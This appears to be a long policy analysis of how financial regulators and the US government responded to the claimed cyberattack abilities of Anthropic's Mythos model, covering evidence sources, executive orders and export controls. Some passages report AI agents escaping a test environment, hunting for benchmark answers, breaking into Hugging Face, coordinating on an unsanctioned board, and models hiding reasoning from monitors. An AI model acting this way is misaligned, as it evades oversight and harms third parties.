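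Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that on April 22 a UK banking industry group announced that the industry was "prepared" for the new models. At the time only about 40 organizations had Mythos Preview, and most were American, so few of the group's members could have used it to search their own software. The group's claim was therefore about as hard for an outsider to check as Anthropic's own. It also looks optimistic in hindsight. In September the FCA published a review of several firms and warned that the discovery of vulnerabilities was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond.

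Finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington in mid-April for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the conversation, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. An executive at a large European bank told the Financial Times, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious", and added that it was too early to know.

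Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20. At Columbia University in April, he said Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Mythos AI raises banking cyber risk concerns, FSB briefing planned* (2026). He added that the issue was how far the model could find exploitable flaws in other systems, which was still an open question.

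Bailey then asked Anthropic for information. By May 18 the company had agreed to brief leading finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defenses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. A bank that learns of a specific flaw in its own software can check for it, but a briefing on only the model's general ability would give officials more information about the claim and no better way to test it.

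In a joint statement on May 15, the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury wrote that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They told firms to make sure boards understood the risk, to fix vulnerabilities faster, to keep track of outside suppliers and open-source code, to limit access to their networks, and to be ready to recover from an attack. They added in a note at the end that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

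The sentence about capability is defensible, but it depends heavily on who counts as a skilled practitioner. Mythos Preview had finished AISI's 20-hour simulated attack in a minority of its attempts, but an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen from it. The sentence's claims about speed and scale are better supported.

### Where the evidence came from

From May to September, several international bodies published analyses. Most discuss Mythos as an example of a broader change, and several are staff papers that do not represent the institution's position. Even so, they gave ministers and supervisors an official description of what the model could do, so the source of that description matters.

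Some of the information in official responses to Mythos came from Anthropic. In a May 7 blog post, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), IMF staff wrote that Mythos could "find and exploit vulnerabilities" in all the major operating systems and browsers, even when used by non-experts. They stated this as fact, although Bloomberg had attributed the same claim to Anthropic a month earlier. No public test supported the full claim in May, because Anthropic had withheld its exploits for browsers and most operating systems, and AISI had tested the model on planted flaws and simulated networks.

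The IMF published a longer treatment in June. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues 2026) devotes a box to Mythos and lists its main sources in an annex. Four of the five are Anthropic documents, and the fifth, AISI's April evaluation, appears under the heading "Key Anthropic Documents on Claude Mythos". The box repeats the benchmark scores and thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported. It adds that AISI "independently confirmed" that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack, but does not mention that seven of the ten attempts failed.

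One of the scores in the box is easy to misread. Adrian and colleagues report that Mythos Preview scored 84% on a test of writing exploits for Firefox 147, against 15.2% for the previous leading model, Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 had written only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, far below 15.2%. If this is the same test, the scores must include partial successes. Mythos Preview's results fit that reading, since its 181 full and 29 partial successes add up to 210, exactly 84% of 250. A supervisor who took the scores as rates of working exploits would have been too alarmed about Mythos Preview and would have overestimated Opus 4.6 as well.

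Adrian and colleagues caution that supervisors who rely too heavily on benchmark scores or "developer-provided certifications" may underestimate a model. They do not discuss the chance of overestimating one. Their main argument depends less on Mythos than the box might suggest, because it would apply to any model good at finding flaws. Banks share operating systems, cloud services and open-source code, so a faster way of finding flaws in any of these could affect many banks at once.

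AISI was the main alternative to Anthropic as a source of evidence about Mythos. It supplied most of the evidence on the models' abilities in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), published on July 20 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that central banks own. The paper reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and said that GPT-5.5 "performed even better". The gap is too small to rank the two models. AISI's suite has 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty, and even if all 95 were at expert level, 2.8 percentage points would be fewer than three tasks. The paper's more cautious conclusion, that Mythos was not unique, holds up well.

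Bailey also relied on AISI. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, sent to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, he cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence of a "step change" in the length and complexity of the software tasks that models could complete.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, used both reported claims and measured results. Its July report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), uses "reported" or "reportedly" in most statements about what the models can do. In a footnote, the ESRB acknowledges "limited data on the real-world application" of the models but calls the available evidence consistent. The report also reproduces AISI's chart of progress on the 32-step attack. Models from the end of 2025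 completed 34% of the attack on average, and the newest could complete all of it.

The ESRB's formal warning, dated June 25 and published on July 7, is more definite. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), "current evidence indicates" that the models can carry out full-scale cyberattacks autonomously, with far greater speed, scale and accuracy than earlier ones. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) states that the board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The July report is more careful about the word "autonomous", explaining that agents can run as part of an automated pipeline without making the whole attack fully autonomous. The warning also went further than the published tests on what matters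 most to banks, because AISI had said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, which large banks are supposed to have.

#### What the authorities measured themselves

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS counted entries in the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities. They found that critical vulnerabilities rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between April 1 and May 18, 2026. They suggested that Mythos and other coding models might be responsible, but cautioned that the counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and of security research.

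Anthropic's reports to open-source projects can explain only a small part of the increase. Ten extra entries a day for 48 days is about 480. On May 22 Anthropic knew of 97 patches for the flaws it had reported. Even if all 97 had become critical entries in the database by May 18, they would make up about a fifth of the rise. Anthropic's partners were also finding flaws in their own products, and people were using other models, so AI may still account for much of the rest. The count can't separate these causes, and it provides little evidence about Mythos in particular.

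Aldasoro and colleagues also estimated that a full attack attempt with Mythos Preview, using 100 million tokens, would cost $5,000 to $10,000. An attempt with other leading models would cost about a fifth as much, and one with the cheapest, such as DeepSeek, as little as $50 to $100. At AISI's April success rate of three in ten, a successful Mythos attack would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000 on average. The cheap models may not succeed however much an attacker spends, because the open models AISI tested stalled at step 11 of 32.

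AISI's own estimates are much lower. It put the cost of 100 million tokens at about $85 for two earlier Anthropic models and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) prints both sets of figures side by side without explaining the more than tenfold difference. It may arise because an agent rereads the same text at every step and AI companies often charge less for repeated text. A supervisor who wanted to know whether ordinary criminals could afford these attacks would get very different answers depending on which estimates they used.

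Third, the BIS measured share prices. Several cybersecurity companies' shares fell sharply relative to the wider market after the announcement. These falls are evidence of what investors believed, and investors had no more access to the model than the supervisors did.

#### Evidence from real break-ins

Crisanto and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that supports financial supervisors. It appeared in September, when more evidence was available. Like the others, they used AISI's tests and Anthropic's figures, often marking the latter "reportedly". They also used ExploitGym, the university benchmark of models' ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Two of its contributors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also worked on Anthropic's April assessment, so the benchmark is less independent than its university origin suggests.

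Crisanto and colleagues' best new evidence was OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July. An agent that was supposed to solve ExploitGym's tasks looked for the answers instead. It used a zero-day flaw to escape its test environment, reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to run code on the company's production systems. Both companies published accounts. Crisanto and colleagues called the incident "preliminary evidence" that abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems, which seems about right. Because it involved OpenAI's models, with their safeguards relaxed and a large computing budget, it supports the general claim about frontier models more than the specific claim about Mythos.

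Before Mythos, between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and stole more than 150 gigabytes of data, using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Ordinary precautions such as patching and changing passwords could have addressed many of the flaws involved. For a supervisor deciding whether to press banks on basic security, this case is arguably more useful than anything Anthropic announced in April, because the attack happened, an outside security firm investigated it, and the tools were already on sale.

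#### How much the agreement is worth

The IMF, the BIS, the ESRB and the Bank of England reached similar views of Mythos, which readers could mistake for the result of separate investigations. None of them reported testing the model, and what they wrote about its abilities came mostly from Anthropic and AISI. The 32-step simulation appears in the BIS, ESRB and IMF papers and in Crisanto and colleagues' paper. All of AISI's published results for Mythos Preview on that simulation come from twenty attempts, ten in April and ten in May. AISI is a good source, and citing it was better than citing the developer, but repeating its result in four more papers does not make the result more certain.

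Bailey's wording was more cautious than most. In a two-page letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, dated August 28 and published on August 31, he wrote that frontier AI "may have the ability" to change how fast, how widely and how cheaply attackers can work (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). The UK statement that his own Bank had signed in May was much less hedged. The difference may be partly because the letter went to governments with very different defenses and also covered government debt, borrowing by investors and the high prices of AI shares.

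### Which responses needed the claim to be true

Crisanto and colleagues list how financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions responded to Mythos. Most reinforced their existing cybersecurity rules rather than writing new ones for AI. Some of these steps were no-regret measures, meaning precautions worth taking whether or not the claims about Mythos were true.

| Tool | Examples | If Anthropic had exaggerated |
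|---|---|---|
| Convening | The April 7 meeting in Washington; a taskforce of Singapore's central bank and its banks | Little lost beyond executives' time |
| Warning | The ESRB's warning; the FSB letter | A conditional warning stands, but a flat statement of ability is wrong |
| Restating expectations | The UK joint statement; Hong Kong's June circular to banks | Most of the advice still holds, but perhaps not the urgency |
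| Seeking access | Bailey's request for a briefing; European banks' talks with Anthropic | Worth doing, since access could expose the exaggeration |
| Planning for severe scenarios | The ESRB's three scenarios; rebuilding systems from nothing | Useful, but harder to justify at high cost |

Meetings took little effort, but they affected how other people saw the claim. When the Treasury Secretary and the Fed Chair call in the country's biggest banks on the day of an announcement, outsiders may reasonably assume that the two officials have seen convincing evidence. Regulators elsewhere began their own meetings within days. If US officials had little besides Anthropic's briefing, some of the alarm that spread in April came from authorities treating each other's reactions as evidence.

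Most of the advice to banks would have been sound without Mythos, and banks already had reason to patch their software. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which attackers got in through unpatched or otherwise exploitable software in 31% of cases, more than by any other route. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency considered critical, down from 38% the year before.

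How fast banks should patch is a harder question, and the answer does depend on whether the claim about Mythos is true. In industry guidance published in June, the UK resilience group anticipated that the time for fixing flaws will shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. But a rushed patch can take down a payment system. The ESRB recalled the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world and cost Fortune 500 companies alone an estimated $5 billion or more. If attackers need weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, a bank should spend some of that time testing the patch, but if they need only hours, waiting is more dangerous than rushing. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, so banks have limited time to install it once it is released.

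The relevant ability, writing exploits for known flaws, is the part of Anthropic's claim with the best outside support. It is close to what ExploitGym measures, although Mythos Preview's successes on that benchmark came with the main defenses switched off. Supervisors therefore had fair grounds for asking banks to move faster, but weaker grounds for implying that a model could get through a well-run bank's defenses on its own.

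The ESRB presented its scenarios as hypothetical and attached no likelihood to them. In the first, criminals use leaked or limited models against small banks and cryptocurrency firms. One bank fails, and depositors move their money to larger banks. In the second, foreign intelligence services gain lasting, undetected access to large EU banks and central banks, and pass what they learn to competitors outside the EU. In the third, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information, then leaks the model so that criminals join in.

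Supervisors can learn from rehearsing the third scenario even if they don't believe Mythos makes it likely, because payment systems also fail for other reasons. Adrian and colleagues mention that a European payment system failed in February 2025 and a British one in 2023, and neither failure involved an AI attack. More extensive preparation is expensive. Bailey wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing on them, according to the account of his August letter in Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). How much a bank should spend on this depends on how likely a destructive attack is, and none of these papers gives a probability.

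Some authorities responded with new measures or plans. Germany's regulator, BaFin, set up a division for short, targeted inspections of banks' computer systems. UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications financial stability* (2026) reports that the Bank of England planned to consult on cyber risk management. Faster inspections help against any new threat, so BaFin risked little if the claims about Mythos proved wrong. New rules last longer and would be harder to undo if the evidence changed.

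### Supervisors without the model

In mid-April, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, BNY and JPMorgan were working with Mythos Preview or preparing to. Most European regulators had not been able to test it, and some told the Financial Times that they felt they were not being kept informed. The law firm CMS reported in *AI and cyber risk* that access went mainly to US organizations after the White House asked Anthropic not to share the model more widely.

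One reason supervisors wanted access was to check Anthropic's claim. For that, they needed one competent tester they could trust, and AISI's results were public from April 13. The EU has no equivalent of AISI yet, so the ESRB relied on the British institute for its main chart. In 2027, the European Commission plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate models' cyber abilities.

The other reason to ask for access was defense, and AISI's report did not help with that. To find its own flaws before an attacker did, a bank in Frankfurt needed the model itself, or someone willing to run it on the bank's code. If Anthropic's claims were true, American banks were fixing problems that their European competitors could not see, though the Europeans had lost little if the claims were exaggerated. They could not tell which was the case, and asking for access was sensible either way.

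OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on April 23, and AISI soon found it roughly level with Mythos Preview on expert tasks. Any supervisor could then examine a model of similar ability on at least some measures, although the public version restricts certain security work. In May, the European Central Bank asked banks to look for vulnerabilities, even minor ones, with the AI tools they already had. Mythos Preview kept a clear lead in writing exploits, so publicly available models were only a partial substitute.

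When Anthropic widened access on June 2, the new users included the payment network Swift and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Crisanto and colleagues list seven EU member states among the new countries. Ten days later, a US export control led Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its July report, the ESRB treated this as evidence that EU institutions could not count on early access to future models. The US government had lifted the restriction on July 1, but the ESRB's point still holds because a bank cannot plan its defenses around a tool that a foreign government can withdraw overnight. Australia's banking regulator calls this "sovereign access" risk and tells banks to consider it alongside the risk of an attack.

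Adrian and colleagues think poorer countries are worse placed. Their banks run much of the same software as banks elsewhere but have fewer people to install patches, and their supervisors have less capacity to oversee them. The banks also depend more on small vendors for custom-built applications, which tend to get fixed later. However, IMF staff noted in May that closed, industry-specific financial software is harder for these models to attack than open-source code. Nobody has published a test of Mythos on such software, so it is unclear how much this protects the banks that use it.

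## How governments responded to Mythos and to models they have not seen

The US government was better placed than any bank supervisor to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Anthropic is an American company, and NIST, which houses CAISI, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not cover other frontier labs or provide for public reporting on the tests.

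The government had also given up one way to learn about models it had not seen. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By April 2026 his administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, and TechRadar refers to an attempt by Trump to blacklist the company.

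### From a mandatory test to a voluntary one

Policy began to shift within a month of the Mythos announcement. Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements on May 5 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block their release.

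At least one draft reportedly went further. In October, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the administration about a plan that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had drawn up in May. According to 李's *共和党斥AI危险论*, a Chinese-language report on the letter, the government would have evaluated each frontier model for 60 days, a limited set of users would have tried it for another 75, and officials could have stopped a model that posed unacceptable risks. Citing press reports, the senators said the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If those reports are right, Anthropic opposed a draft that would have required the government to test the kind of model Anthropic had just warned about.

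On May 21 Trump canceled the planned signing of a later draft, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. He signed a narrower order on June 2 without the usual public ceremony, according to The Next Web.

| Version | Participation | Government's time with a model | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May draft, as the senators describe it | Mandatory | 60 days, then 75 days of limited use | Yes, for unacceptable risks |
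| Draft that Trump rejected on May 21 | Voluntary | Up to 90 days | None |
| Order of June 2 | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | None |

The 90-day figure comes from the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which also reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Tech Policy Press found that both the rejected draft and the final order ruled out licensing, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

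Accounts differ on who got the window shortened. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and still an adviser. The senators point to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, who reportedly raised concerns with Trump. All three may have helped. Neither account describes anyone basing the 30 days on how long a test takes, and the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible weakness of the order that the review could be too short to find the risks.

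### How the order works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about models that can attack or defend computer systems. It gave agencies until August 1 to develop a classified set of benchmarks and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models", but the order does not define the threshold.

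A participating developer first asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days. They also jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Some coverage wrongly describes them as running up to the public release. If the order had been in force in April and Anthropic had volunteered, officials would have had Mythos Preview for up to 30 days before Apple, JPMorganChase and the other launch partners got it, even though Anthropic had no plan for a general release.

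The order also told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in which companies and agencies would divide up the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which to fix first. This was worth doing even if Anthropic had exaggerated, because open-source maintainers were already patching flaws much more slowly than Anthropic was reporting them. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities, but named no participants. These details come from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by a nonprofit that wants the administration to publish its rules. A senior official conceded at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew a 2015 law that shields companies from liability for sharing threat information.

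The last sentence of Section 3 of the order rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Joining is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. The sentence on licensing also gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials may do under Section 3. The Commerce Department has separate powers over exports, and it used them ten days later.

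### How far Mythos was the cause

The order mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic. Its stated reason is that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The link to Mythos comes from journalists. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR story, says the White House reversed course because more powerful models had alarmed some federal officials, and it singles out Anthropic's April announcement. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* says only that "it is understood" that concern about Anthropic's models led to the order.

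The order's timing and content support them. Trump signed it eight weeks after the announcement, and much of it deals with finding and fixing software flaws, the subject of Anthropic's claim. The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had also summoned the largest banks over Mythos. Mythos very probably hastened the order. It is less clear that the order would have looked different without Mythos, because GPT-5.5, a comparable model, came out only weeks later.

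### The directive of June 12

On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, including Americans, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

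According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, another company had apparently told the bureau that foreign adversaries might get around the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The bureau acted before the classified tests in the June 2 order could have been ready. If that account is right, officials responded to one company's claim about another's product without an agreed test to check it. Anthropic called the directive a "misunderstanding" and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", according to The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

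Outsiders could not judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the directive. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. This outcome did not settle the dispute, because Anthropic's best products were off the market and it had good reason to accept such terms whether or not the loophole was serious.

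Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) treated the directive as the licensing regime that the June 2 order had disclaimed. That reading is slightly too strong for a single order that lasted 18 days, though a developer could reasonably fear another one. An anonymous legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why any company would volunteer its models if it thought inaccurate government tests could lead to such drastic action.

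Companies did keep volunteering. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. Their cooperation might mean that the expert was wrong, or that the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and wanted officials on their side before a launch.

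### A framework that only companies have seen

On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The material was unclassified, but the official reportedly said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the administration went through the framework with executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

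People briefed on the meetings leaked some of the details to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" was not clearly defined. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told industry they were thinking of including them. The exemption probably mattered little at first, because open models were still well behind closed ones in AISI's tests. It will matter more if open models catch up, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

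In late August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), which is more than the framework covers. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

Protect Democracy had asked for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records, and sued on September 1. The government handed over 132 pages that month. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes its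 list of them:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI labs, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming the trusted partners who could have a covered model before release.

The earliest message on the list predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing customers for early access before they had finished writing the rules. The draft order is dated three days after Trump canceled the first signing, so work on it resumed quickly or never stopped.

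The grounds for withholding the framework are harder to follow. One was the exemption for national security secrets, which by law covers only properly classified information. But in August an official had described the material as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely in August. Another ground was the exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice, which seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials had already gone over with the companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

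### What the secrecy protects

There is good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train models on them and criminals could use any working attacks they contain. The reason to hide the exact threshold is weaker. A developer could in principle adjust a model to score just below it, but in a voluntary scheme, a developer that wants to avoid review can decline to take part.

Most critics are not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy excluded them from its request and asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the identity of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also called for publication, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*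 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they argue that sharing the rules with only the largest labs disadvantages smaller ones and makes it easier for the large ones to shape the rules in their own favor. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know little about, which would defeat the scheme's purpose.

Whether to publish the names of the trusted partners is harder to decide. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists. Attackers could also use a published list to find organizations that hold a powerful hacking tool. But early access is valuable, and without names or criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are giving it to the organizations that most need it or to those they favor. Publishing the criteria but not the names would address much of both concerns. The Federation of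 American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST write such criteria.

The Federation is also concerned that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, which gives it a use for the models it is assessing. The Federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that have security clearances and take no money from AI developers. The centers would be independent of those developers but much less independent of the government, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department.

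Outsiders cannot verify a classified result any more than they can verify a company's announcement. If the NSA clears a model, a bank or a foreign government learns that officials were satisfied but not what they tested. By contrast, AISI's April report on Mythos Preview described its tests in enough detail for readers to see their limits. The US may have lost its nearest equivalent, CAISI's published evaluations. In June, Senator Budd's office asked about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing them (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

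Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face break-in. About six weeks after the incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published their analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The analysis depended on OpenAI's goodwill, since OpenAI had invited both groups, but it still gave the public far more detail about one failure than the government has given about how it tests any model.

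### Britain and the EU

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that US allies were also unsure how the American reviews would work. Britain had less need to know because AISI tests frontier models itself before release. Developers take part voluntarily, as in the US, but Levi and colleagues consider the government's role in testing more firmly established in Britain. Britain published its own findings on Mythos Preview six days after the announcement. However, it cannot make a developer hand over a model, and its results depend on staying on good terms with the labs.

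The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the EU has no testing institute of its own, so it had to ask Anthropic for access. ENISA got that access on June 2, the day Trump signed his order, and could use it to check some of Anthropic's claims if it has staff with the time and skill to do so.

Anthropic said that the June 12 directive did not affect its other models, which would include Mythos Preview, so ENISA may have kept the access it had to that model. But ENISA could not have gained access to the newer models while the directive was in force.

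### Stronger models that nobody outside has tested

In all of these cases officials at least knew which model they were discussing. On November 24 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

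The evidence for this account varies widely from claim to claim. The claim about ability has public support. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Unlike those proofs, the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that unreleased models are hard to control, because such models carried it out. But it happened in July, with the safeguards relaxed. For the claim about hidden reasoning in the newest models, Mills relies only on sources and gives no test results or model names, so an outsider cannot tell how often the failures happened or how serious they were. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but people who take part in the same internal debates may be repeating each other.

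In the replies Mills quotes, neither company confirms or disputes what the sources said about the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model in order to improve security.

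Anthropic's first point exposes a gap in the US framework. The government's 30 days of access end when a developer gives a covered model to trusted partners. If a lab keeps a model for its own use, as some people at both companies reportedly favor, there is no release to partners and so no date that determines when the 30 days start. The developer can still ask whether a model under development is covered, but it doesn't have to. In addition, the benchmarks measure skill at cyberattacks, but the sources' main worry was whether anyone can control the models.

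*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that four senators responded publicly within about a day. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to put the matter off until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress must step up. Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development. They were reacting to a news report about models that had no public test results. Kelly's proposal makes sense even to someone who doubts the report, because examiners inside the labs could find out whether it was accurate, but a pause is much harder to justify if the sources were wrong.

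The administration had been moving in another direction. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reported that on October 1 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry. The White House had also backed an industry accord on superintelligence that Trump called morally binding. Warren and Blumenthal objected that the accord was no substitute for enforceable rules. In their October letter they also asked what the government does when a model fails its tests, which the published order does not specify.

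Some lawmakers distrust the warnings. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on October 5 and told him to avoid alarmism. He saw a contradiction in the company preparing to sell shares to the public while warning that its technology might lead to human extinction. His objection is weaker against the November report, because its warnings came from employees, some of whom feared that their executives would put profit ahead of safety.

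## Why an AI company may overstate or understate what its model can do

When Moreno told Anthropic's chief executive to avoid alarmism, part of the complaint was about the company's motives. A company preparing to sell shares gains if people think its technology is powerful, and warning that the technology might end humanity makes it seem powerful. But the company may also face more tests if officials think its models are dangerous, which gives it a reason to understate what they can do. Officials who cannot test a model often have little besides these motives to help them judge the company's claims.

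### Motives in both directions

| Listener | How a large claim can pay | How a small claim can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Raises the price they will pay for shares | Leaves fewer promises to be sued over |
| Customers | Wins sales | Limits liability if the model fails or does harm |
| Recruits | Attracts people who want to work on the strongest models | Reassures people who worry about safety |
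| Governments | Gives the company a say in policy | Avoids tests, delays and export controls |
| Rivals | May discourage them from competing | Does not show them what is possible |
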